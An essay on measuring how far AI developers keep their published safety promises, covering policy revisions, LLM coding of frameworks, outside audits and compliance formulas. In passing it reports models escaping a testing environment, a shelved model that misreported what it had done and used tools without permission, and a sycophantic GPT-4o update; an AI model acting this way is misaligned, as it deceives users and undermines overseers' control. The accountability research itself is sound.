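These percentages compare a text with an ideal and don't measure compliance, so a company that scores 34% could be keeping all of its promises or none of them. xAI, for instance, released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues report this and still score the framework as written. They warn that their scores may be too low for firms that do more than they publish and too high for firms that do less. The scale's wording makes it easy to mistake the scores for measures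 of compliance, since a 50% score refers to "evidence of partial implementation" even though the scorers read only the framework.

The scoring process was weaker than the one for constitutions. One researcher gave the first scores in three of the areas and another did so for governance, then two more reviewed all the scores until disagreements were minimal. Because the reviewers started from existing scores, we can't tell how often two people scoring a framework independently would agree. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. But the researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so a sceptical reader can redo any of them.

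Those quotations are more useful than the totals for measuring the compliance gap, because a promise that matches none of the 65 criteria adds nothing to the score.

### Scoring conduct against the text in force

Anthropic's 34% applies to version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, and five of them took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. An evaluation of Anthropic's conduct "in 2026" could therefore refer to any of six texts.

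The move to version 3.0 was the largest change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that, under the original policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, describes one aim as making developers work urgently to reduce risks. Version 2.2 kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, regardless of what other companies did.

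Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it writes that it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It describes a collective action problem in which one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections. The careless firms would then set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

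Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own protections fall short of theirs. The wording in both cases is still "we will delay", so a coder who recorded only firmness would find no change between the versions. But the delay used to depend on the state of Anthropic's own models and safeguards, and it now depends on the company's beliefs about its competitors.

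How the release pause of November 2026 is scored depends on the policy version. Under version 2.2, holding back a model because safeguards had fallen behind could count as keeping a promise. Under version 3.4, it counts as keeping one only if either situation applied, and otherwise it is overperformance. Version 3.4 also includes promises that version 2.2 lacked, such as the regular risk reports, so a single total score could rise even though the promise to pause covers fewer cases.

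In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and disclosed that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days later than its own three-month interval allowed (Anthropic, 2026). It extended the interval to six months in the next version of the policy, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed and lower-quality testing. The reason is plausible and the delay trivial, but an evaluator who scored those tests against the new text would find no breach.

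Small edits can matter too. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer covered sophisticated insiders, saying the threats in question didn't warrant it. Since July 2026 it has promised to show completely unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance as before. On 26 May 2026, version 3.3 revised the rules on the analyses in the 30-day clause coded above, so a determination made in April falls under older wording.

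Anthropic explains its changes, but Stelling and colleagues found that some developers' commitments had weakened without clear justification. They argue that without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell sensible adaptation from retreat. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. If drafts count as commitments, an evaluator would need to ask whether xAI had taken the precautions attached to those thresholds. Counting only final texts would leave nothing to check. Either rule is reasonable if the evaluator adopts it in advance and applies it to every company.

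Evaluators shouldn't rely on developers to keep old texts available. Anthropic's policy page lists every earlier version, but the policy commits the company only to keeping the current one on the website. The page has marked-up comparisons for several minor revisions but none for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite. Anthropic keeps better records of its roadmap. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording and target date of each former goal. Anthropic set one of these goals, on finding ways around its own safeguards, in February 2026 with a target date of January 2027, and reports completing it in October. Anthropic explicitly declines to call these goals hard commitments, but the archive makes them easier to check than many firm promises.

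For each promise, an evaluator needs a start date, an end date, the text that replaced it and the developer's stated reason for the change. If a developer extends a deadline before it expires, it is probably fairest to score conduct against the original date and record the extension beside the score.

### Language models as coders

Coding a dozen frameworks by hand, and recoding each one whenever it changes, takes a lot of work, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it.

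Most of these evaluations measure agreement between coders with a statistic that corrects for chance. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction matters when most answers are the same. Two coders who each answer "no" to 90% of questions at random will agree 82% of the time, so a pair who agree 88% of the time have an alpha of only about 0.33. Safety frameworks lack most of the practices that evaluators ask about, so most answers are "no" and raw agreement overstates how reliable the coding is.

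In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated yes-or-no coding tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts for each. Thirteen models and three doctoral students followed the same written instructions. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model but the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven, the students' alpha was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

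The models and the students also had trouble with the same texts. On the easier tasks, the models matched the third student about 89% of the time when the other two agreed about a text, compared with 66% when they disagreed. For one task, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved, though two weaker ones got worse. The students had no training or practice, so a trained team might have beaten the models. Even so, the result suggests that an evaluator will often gain more from a better rule about hidden triggers than from a better coder.

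Results on AI policy documents are less encouraging. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) had five models rate, from 0 to 5 on 15 topics, how similar documents such as the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda and American executive policy were. Three human experts rated two pairs of documents, and their ratings were mostly close to one another. The models' ratings differed from the experts' by one to two points on average, a large gap on this scale, and the choice of model substantially changed the results. However, most of the five models were fairly small, and rating similarity calls for looser judgement than answering yes or no. Stronger models given narrower questions may well do better.

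Agreement among models is not evidence that they are right. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) used three models to code privacy policies, and they agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.858 on Fleiss' kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. Against existing human codes, accuracy was 81.3% on passages where all three human coders had agreed and 57.7% on disputed ones. Models from different companies probably share much of their training data, so they can make the same mistakes. Coding AI frameworks can also involve a conflict of interest, since the model may come from a company under evaluation. Using models from several developers would at least show whether each one favours its maker.

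Human experts also disagree with one another. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six people with legal training judged whether technical documents complied with the EU's AI Act, and three of them read each excerpt. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.651 despite a training session. Much of the disagreement came from two people, one consistently harsh and the other consistently lenient, and removing them raised alpha to 0.786. An evaluator can detect that kind of bias only if several coders score the same texts independently.

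Nakamura and colleagues suggest having several models code every text and sending the ones on which the models disagree to human reviewers. Where clearer rules don't settle a case, they propose reporting a range. Suppose a framework yields 40 possible promises, of which 22 are clearly firm, 10 are clearly not and 8 could go either way. The range for firm promises would be 55% to 75%, depending on whether the doubtful ones count as firm. A single figure of 65% would look more precise but hide that a fifth of the possible promises are doubtful.

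## Gathering evidence of what developers do

After listing a developer's promises, an evaluator has to find out how far the developer keeps each one in practice. The evaluator records this as a number, called the *de facto score*. Evaluators can base the score on seven kinds of evidence, and the developer has some control over most of them.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who controls it | Likely error |
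| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's own reports | Tests and decisions that leave no other public trace | The developer | Flatters the developer, except where it admits a lapse |
| Written answers to questions | The developer's account of a particular promise | The developer, though the evaluator picks the questions | Lists activity instead of results |
| Outside tests of released models | How a model behaves | The tester | Misses internal conduct and can fail good answers |
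| Incident records | Failures that somebody noticed | Victims, journalists, regulators and the developer | Misses hidden failures and counts more against popular models |
| Court and securities filings | Statements that carry legal penalties if false | Lawyers | Overstates fault in complaints and danger in risk warnings |
| Staff and whistleblowers | Whether daily work follows the policy | Individuals, under pressure from their employer | Either direction |
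| Auditors with inside access | Whether internal records support public claims | The auditor, within terms the developer accepts | Leans towards what the developer agrees to show |

### What developers write about themselves

For most promises about internal work, the developer's own documents are the first and often the only evidence. They are most believable where they embarrass the company. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post that reviews the company's 186-page document for security specialists, highlights one such passage. In it, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. Outsiders would have had little chance of finding that gap. If evaluators mark a firm down for such admissions, but not a rival that has nothing to admit because it looked less hard, they will discourage firms from looking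 for problems.

Errors that favor a developer can be small. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic based part of this argument on an internal survey about use of the model, and it had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing.

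METR would probably have rejected the conclusion of Anthropic's risk report if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A scorer who checked only whether Anthropic had published the report would have given it full marks, even though its evidence didn't support its main claim.

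Evaluators can also ask the developer directly. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, wrote to companies that had signed the White House commitments or a 2024 accord on AI in elections. It asked each for a written statement by mid-January, preferably addressing the numbered commitments one at a time, and said it would use the statements to judge whether each company had kept its commitments.

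The replies varied widely. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, answered the same day with a link to an earlier update. The chip designer Arm sent one paragraph about standards for tracing digital content. Amazon answered twelve days after the deadline. Its reply (Schrantz, 2025) listed eight "dimensions" of responsible AI, described the company's testing and named the industry groups it belonged to, but didn't match any of this to the numbered commitments.

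Google went through the White House list by number. Under the promise to red-team its models (deliberately try to make them misbehave), it first listed a $10 million fund for independent researchers, which isn't a test of Google's own models. Further down, it mentioned its own continuing red-teaming but gave no results. On protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, Google wrote that it keeps its models on infrastructure where it "can apply" its security framework. A coder who gives a promise less credit for "may" than for "will" should be equally strict when a company's answer says "can".

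Narrower questions seem to work better. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it sent the company an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. OpenAI wrote the answers itself, but a company takes a bigger risk when it gives a tester a specific false answer than when it makes a vague true statement to the public.

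### Testing a model against its developer's own text

Outsiders can check some promises without the developer's help. Several developers publish behaviour specifications, which describe how their models should respond to users, and anyone with access to a model can compare its answers with the specification.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against statements from OpenAI's Model Spec (46 statements), the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude (49) and Google's rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot (23). For each statement, GPT-4.1 invented situations in which the statement would matter and then wrote prompts. For the instruction to be "rationally optimistic", for example, it invented a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. A judge model rated the attempts from 1 to 5, and the ratings guided the next round. The researchers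 kept 20 prompts per statement, or 2,360 in total, spread across the ratings so that they would draw both compliant and non-compliant answers. They checked a small random sample by hand.

A judge model then assessed whether each answer complied with the relevant statement, using examples of good and bad responses. For the main result, each developer's own model both answered the prompts and judged the answers. The reasoning is that a developer's model should at least satisfy the developer's specification according to the developer's own judge.

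| Developer | Share of answers that its own model judged compliant |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 81.6% |
| OpenAI | 75.9% |
| Google | 64% |

Averaging the verdicts of judges from all three companies changed the scores little. But the scores don show which company keeps its word best, because each was given a different test. Google's rules date from 2022 and come from a different system than the Gemini models tested, so it is doubtful that they were a promise about Gemini. The prompts also deliberately mixed easy and hard cases, so a score of 76% doesn't mean that ordinary users see a violation in one answer out of four. And GPT-4.1 wrote the prompts, answered them and judged the answers during the search, which may have produced questions that were unusually hard or easy for OpenAI's models.

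The judges sometimes read statements too literally. Under OpenAI's specification, models were supposed to help prevent imminent harm, but also to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. The judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency. Ahmed and colleagues blame both the judges and the wording of the statement. Checking the lowest-scoring statements by hand would catch this kind of error, and an evaluator should do so before accusing anyone of a breach.

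A model can violate its developer's principles even if the developer sincerely meant to follow them, so a correct finding of non-compliance is only indirect evidence of what the developer did. Developers shape a model's behaviour by rewarding some answers over others in training, and the result can differ from what they wanted. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's specification. OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted different feedback signals, which is a plausible explanation.

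How to score such a case depends on the wording of the promise. If a developer promised that its model would not flatter users, it breaks the promise when the model does so, whatever the developer intended. If it promised to train the model towards honesty, the relevant conduct is how it trained the model, tested it before release and responded when something went wrong. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, which counts in its favour, but Ahmed and colleagues note that the company disclosed little more about its behaviour tests until much later.

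### Incidents, filings and staff

Incident records cover failures that have already happened, whether a journalist, a victim or the developer reported them. For example, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a testing environment. These records are good evidence that something went wrong, but an incident doesn't always mean the developer broke a promise. The records are also poor evidence of how often failures happen, because a model with a hundred times as many users will have more recorded incidents, and so will a developer that monitors its systems closely.

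Court records can contain internal emails and sworn testimony that no company would volunteer. But they exist only where somebody sued, and a complaint is one side's allegation until a court tests it. Congress can also compel disclosure, without waiting for a lawsuit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows about the pace of its research.

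Securities filings are useful evidence because a company can face penalties for misleading investors. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. The company meets it when it observes or expects improvement in its models' overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is plausibly the cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in early November 2026 Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and not what it had observed in current ones. Companies tend to overstate risks in such filings, because they are more likely to get into trouble for leaving out a risk than for listing one that never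 materialises.

Employees know whether people follow a policy day to day, but they often see only part of the company. During METR's later work at Anthropic, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI help now let them try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the company's faster progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) also describes informal emoji polls in which staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

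Whistleblowers are sometimes the only way to learn that a developer skipped a test and hid the fact. Few come forward, because they risk their jobs and often valuable shares. Those who do may have a grievance, so a dated document from a whistleblower is much stronger evidence than a recollection. Silence from staff is weak evidence that all is well, particularly at a company that makes departing employees sign confidentiality agreements.

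### Auditors with inside access

Many promises concern facts that only the developer knows. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, whether its results generalise, or whether the company softened or withheld bad ones. They propose giving independent auditors secure access to non-public material, including training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. The auditors would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its stated policies, the law and industry best practice.

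The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much confidence they justify. The first level, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the peak of current practice, relies heavily on information the company supplies and mostly concerns a particular system. The second uses more non-public information, depends less on the company's word and covers the whole organisation. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They say the top two levels aren't yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth. Some of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, so they have a professional interest in more auditing, though few others seem to know enough to design it.

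METR's reviews of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 differed widely in what the reviewers saw and who controlled the text.

| Published | Subject | Main evidence | Anthropic's power over the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, all from Anthropic, plus a few tests by METR | Could review and edit the summary before METR signed it off |
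| 20 October | Misalignment section of the August risk report | The internal version of the report alone | Could veto publication or redact anything |
| 5 November | Speed of AI research at Anthropic | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Could redact non-public information |

For the September evaluation, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model to run its own tests. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review and that they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing it. The November investigation had many redactions but was much deeper than the October review, so the number of redactions would be a poor measure of an outside review's value.

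Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the scale of that investigation. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR saw scores for unreleased models and internal measures of training. It neither asked for nor got the chance to try those models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

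Inside access let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that, in the public version of the August risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but that it didn't yet believe the speed had doubled. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that exceeding a factor of two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

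METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but judged that the report understated the acceleration and that the company had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. This doesn't make Anthropic's public statement false, but the company had chosen the more reassuring answer to a close question, and nobody outside the company could have known it was close. This matters for compliance because a company's private reading of a threshold can determine which of its promises apply.

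An inside reviewer can also find internal dates. Brinsa writes that one of the most useful in METR's work was the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees. An evaluator would need such dates to score the 30-day clause in Anthropic's policy.

The weakness is that readers can't check the auditor. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could report that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder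 to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

The evidence that remains public supports METR's main conclusion only loosely. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a composite of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's overall judgement that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks also drew on evidence that isn't public. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found what they were looking for. An evaluator should still treat the judgement as testimony from a well-placed expert, and weigh it differently from data that anyone can reanalyse.

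### Decisions that cost something

Nearly all of the evidence so far consists of statements about what developers do. Decisions that cost a developer money or slow its work are stronger evidence, because a firm that didn't mean its promises would be less willing to make such decisions.

A hypothetical example shows how much more an observer can learn from a shelved model than from a model card, a short report on a model's tests and limits. Suppose sincere developers publish model cards for 95% of their releases and insincere ones for 80%. An observer who starts at even odds that a developer is sincere should raise that probability only to 54% after seeing a model card. Now suppose sincere developers shelve 60% of the finished models that fail their safety tests, and insincere ones shelve 10%. An observer who starts at even odds and sees a developer shelve such a model should raise the probability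 to 86%.

OpenAI made a decision of this kind in September 2026, when it chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported the company's confirmation. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the reasons in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. It sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

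Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI didn't release the model, but they have only OpenAI's word for the test results and the motive. A company that cared nothing for its promises might also have held the model back to protect its sales, because customers don't want an agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions, and the decision followed a summer of news about AI systems going rogue. If an insincere developer would do that 40% of the time instead of 10%, the observer should end up at 60% instead of 86%. The decision is still better evidence than any sentence in a framework, though its cost was limited because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

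xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, despite its promise to share evaluation results. A company that has run its tests can write them up in days, so the omission suggests that xAI either hadn't finished the tests or gave little priority to reporting them.

xAI's side of the story supports the second explanation. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, wrote on X soon after the launch that it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card in August, about six weeks after the release. So the clearest failure was one of disclosure, and it was a late disclosure in the end. Whether xAI completed adequate tests before it released the model is a separate question, on which the public had only an adviser's word at the time.

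The two cases don't prove that OpenAI generally keeps its promises better than xAI does. Each case involves a single decision, the decisions were made more than a year apart, and the promises were different. OpenAI has also been accused of leaving out the risk tiers in its own framework, which would have been easy to publish.

### When the search finds nothing

How much an evaluator learns from finding no evidence of a promised test depends on where a breach would have shown up. Suppose the probability of a breach is 50% before the search. If a breach would leave a public trace nine times in ten, finding nothing lowers that probability to about 9%. If it would leave a trace only one time in ten, the probability falls only to about 47%. An evaluator who treated both results as "no breach" would reward secrecy. Treating both as "breach" would repeat Anthropic's mistake with the missing survey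 answer, but this time to the developer's disadvantage.

A workable rule has four grades.

| Grade | When to give it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence of keeping | A record or an observer shows that the developer did what it promised | OpenAI's published assessment of GPT-6 under its Preparedness Framework |
| Evidence of breach | A record, test or admission shows that it didn't, or a promised publication is missing after its due date | Grok 4's missing model card |
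| No evidence found | A documented search turned up nothing reliable either way | Whether Anthropic has made a determination that starts its 30-day clock |
| Not applicable | The condition attached to the promise didn't arise | An outside review that Anthropic owes only if a risk report leaves out something important |

A lack of public evidence counts as a breach only when the developer promised to make something public. For other promises, the evaluator should ask the developer before recording "no evidence found", and should note where they searched, what they asked and any refusal to answer. The evaluator should also record who supplied the evidence and whether that person or company gained from it. A favourable statement from the developer alone can support "evidence of keeping", but the entry should note that nobody else has confirmed it. An admission against the developer's interest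 needs less confirmation.

The same omission can need two entries, one for whether the developer published its results and one for whether it did the work. On the day xAI released Grok 4, the missing model card was evidence that xAI had broken its promise to share results, but it was no evidence either way about whether xAI had run the tests. The dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers depends on the same distinction. If OpenAI promised to publish a tier for each model, leaving the tiers out of the documentation is evidence of breach. If it promised only to assign a tier, the entry should be "no evidence found", which OpenAI could change by publishing the tiers.

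## Calculating the distance between promise and conduct

After grading every promise, an evaluator has to combine the grades into a figure that readers can compare across firms. Scholars of constitutions have used at least four formulas for this, and the same firm can rank best under one and worst under another.

Each formula needs a list of things an actor might promise. Below, n is the number of things on the list, P is the number the actor promises, K is the number of promises it keeps, and U is the number of listed things it does without promising them.

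### Four formulas

Law and Versteeg used a *ratio*, K/P, in their work on sham constitutions, which covered 15 rights. A country got one point for each right in its constitution, and up to one point for how well it protected that right in practice. K is the total of the practice points for the promised rights, and P is the number of promised rights. A country that promised four rights, fully protected two, half protected one and ignored the last would score 2.5/4, or about 0.63. They call the measure "constitutional underperformance", although a higher score means better performance.

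Their list of worst shams is probably not based on the ratio alone, since Law wrote in I-CONnect that the list was lenient towards countries that promised little. A country that broke its only promise would have a ratio of zero, the same as a country that broke all 15. A ranking that distinguishes between those two countries must also account for how much each one promised.

In *Post-socialist constitutions*, Metelska-Szaniawska (2021) used a *signed difference*. For seven civil and political rights, such as freedom of the press and protection from torture, she added up what a constitution promised, subtracted everything the government did in practice, and divided by the number of rights, giving (P − K − U)/n. The result runs from −1 to +1 and is positive when a government promises more than it practises.

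Since P − K is the number of broken promises, the formula lets unpromised good conduct cancel out broken promises. A government that broke three promises and respected three rights it had never promised would score zero, the same as a government that kept every promise and did nothing more. This probably distorted the results little in her sample, because post-socialist constitutions generally contain broad lists of rights and leave less good conduct unpromised. The distortion could be larger elsewhere, since *Constitutional Overperformance* (Metelska-Szaniawska and Lewczuk, 2019) found that governments around the world commonly respect rights their constitutions don't mention.

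Mataic and Finke (2018), in *Compliance gaps and the failed promises of religious freedoms*, counted how many of 21 religious freedoms each constitution promised, and compared the count with a score based on 65 kinds of government restriction. One version of the score covered restrictions on all religions, and another covered restrictions on minorities. Because the scales had different lengths, they standardised both the count and the score by subtracting the average for all countries and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely countries spread around that average. Their *standardised difference* is z(promises) − z(practice), where z is a standardised score. This difference measures the gap only if a higher practice score means more freedom.

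The promises and the restrictions in this measure don't match item by item. A government's gap grows even when it restricts something its constitution never mentioned, so the gap is only a rough guide to whether the government broke its promises.

*The Comparative Constitutional Compliance Database*, built by Jerg Gutmann, Katarzyna Metelska-Szaniawska and Stefan Voigt, scores each of 14 items 1 if the constitution contains it and the government follows it, 0 if the constitution contains it and the government doesn't follow it, and 0.5 if the constitution leaves it out, whatever the government does. A simple average of these scores is (K + 0.5(n − P))/n, where n is the number of items, P is the number promised and K is the number of promises kept. An actor that promises nothing scores 0.5, and its score can change only if it makes promises and then keeps or breaks them.

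### Three firms under the same formulas

Suppose an evaluator has a list of 14 possible promises and complete information about three AI developers. Firm A makes ten of the promises, keeps six, and does nothing else on the list. Firm B makes two, keeps both, and does five other things on the list that it never promised. Firm C makes no promises and does six things on the list.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
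| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio | 6/10 = 0.60 | 2/2 = 1.00 | Undefined |
| Signed difference | (10 − 6)/14 = 0.29 | (2 − 7)/14 = −0.36 | (0 − 6)/14 = −0.43 |
| Half-point average | (6 + 2)/14 = 0.57 | (2 + 6)/14 = 0.57 | 7/14 = 0.50 |

Firms A and C each do six things on the list and B does seven, so nearly all of the variation in the table comes from what the firms promised.

The ratio measures how reliably a firm keeps its promises, regardless of how ambitious they are. Firm B gets a perfect score for keeping two promises and would get the same score if both were trivial. Firm C has no score, which is right for measuring whether a firm keeps its word but inconvenient for anyone who wants to rank every firm in the industry.

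Under the signed difference, a firm scores better by doing more than it announced. If a lower score is better, Firm C ranks first, even though it could stop all six practices at any time without breaking a promise.

The half-point average rises with the surplus of kept promises over broken ones. It equals 0.5 + (kept − broken)/2n, so Firm A, with six kept and four broken, ties with Firm B, with two kept and none broken. That tie is hard to defend if the score is meant to measure honesty, but it makes more sense if the score is meant to measure how far a firm has successfully bound itself. On this list, a firm that kept five promises out of five would score 0.68 and a firm that kept one out of one would score 0.54, while the ratio would give both 1.00. A firm that broke five out of five would score 0.32 and a firm that broke one out of one would score 0.46, while the ratio would give both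 zero.

The table omits the standardised difference because it depends on which other firms are in the sample. Mataic and Finke included only constitutions with at least one promise, so Firm C would drop out. With only A and B left, standardising treats a difference of eight promises as equal to a difference of one practice, and the firms score 2 and −2. Adding a Firm D that promises 12 things and does exactly those 12 lowers Firm A's score to 1.35, though Firm A has not changed. Firm D scores −0.47, as if it had done more than it promised. One more country makes little difference in a sample of 164, but with a dozen AI developers the measure is too unstable to use.

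Two of the other formulas depend on the length of the list. If the evaluator added 14 items that no firm promises or does, Firm A's signed difference would halve to 0.14 and its half-point average would fall to 0.54, while its ratio would stay at 0.60.

A firm can improve its score under any of the formulas by deleting promises. If Firm A withdrew the four promises it breaks, its ratio would rise to 1.00, its signed difference would fall to zero and its half-point average would rise to 0.71, without any change in its conduct.

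The ratio comes closest to measuring the compliance gap, which is one minus the ratio, or 0.40 for Firm A. The ratio leaves out a lot, so it should be reported with other figures.

### How the database scores 175 countries

The 14 rules in *The Comparative Constitutional Compliance Database* include property rights, judicial independence, free media and protection from torture. Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt took the promises from the Comparative Constitutions Project's coding of each constitution. They measured conduct using ratings from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project for which more than 3,500 country experts assess political institutions. They matched the two for each country and year from 1900 to 2020, which produced 10,878 observations.

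Sometimes several questions cover the same rule. A constitution counts as promising media freedom if it either guarantees a free press or bans censorship. But a government counts as keeping that promise only if it passes every matching test of conduct, in this case both little censorship and little harassment of journalists. This makes a rule easier to promise than to keep, which lowers the compliance scores.

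V-Dem typically rates conduct on five levels, and the database counts the top two as compliance. The database's builders interpret the second level as weaker enforcement without intentional or systematic disregard by the government. That interpretation fits freedom of assembly well enough, since officials at the second level generally allow peaceful gatherings but "in rare cases arbitrarily deny" them.

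At the second level of one of the two V-Dem scales for freedom of association, a government deliberately uses fines, firings and the denial of social services to deter opposition groups. V-Dem's example is Putin's Russia. The database would count such a government as compliant only if it also passed a separate test on which groups it allows to exist. The lesson for AI developers is to write a separate threshold for each promise, because "second best" may be much worse on one scale than on another.

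The threshold for counting a promise as broken can matter more than the formula. Mataic and Finke cite an earlier count by Grim and Finke, who found that 86% of the 130 countries promising religious freedom had at least one law denying it, but only 38% had four or more. An evaluator could report either figure as the share of governments that break their promise.

A single pass/fail cutoff also hides differences among the cases on each side of it. A strict deadline rule would give zero to both Anthropic's evaluations, which were three days late, and Grok 4's model card, which was about six weeks late. Partial points, like those Law and Versteeg gave for rights, would preserve the difference, but coders would then have to agree on how many points a late report should get.

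To combine the 14 scores, Gutmann and his co-authors applied factor analysis to each of the database's four groups of rules. This technique estimates a latent trait from indicators that tend to rise and fall together, and it gives the most weight to the indicators most typical of their group. They found one dominant factor in each group. They then averaged the four group scores and rescaled the result so that the average country-year is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A final score of 1 therefore means that a government did one standard deviation better than average, not that it kept all its promises. In the 1950s, Costa Rica had the highest score, at 1.86, and Hungary the lowest, at −1.65.

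They also calculated a version based on Law and Versteeg's ratio, leaving out any rule the constitution doesn't contain. The two versions correlate at 0.92, so the choice between them changes little for countries. It is likely to affect AI developers' scores more. The average constitution in the data contains about nine of the 14 rules, and the two methods converge as that number approaches 14, but AI developers promise much less evenly, as Firms A, B and C do. The ratio version also has 246 fewer country-years than the half-point version, because the ratio can't be calculated for a constitution with no promises.

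V-Dem also asks its experts how far each country's leaders respect the constitution in general. That rating correlates at 0.67 with the half-point version and at 0.73 with the ratio version, so each version shares about half of its variation with the rating. The largest disagreements are about particular regions. For example, the experts rate the Middle East only slightly below the world average, but it is among the lowest regions in the database. The agreement between the measures is weaker confirmation than it looks, because V-Dem's experts also supplied the database's data on conduct.

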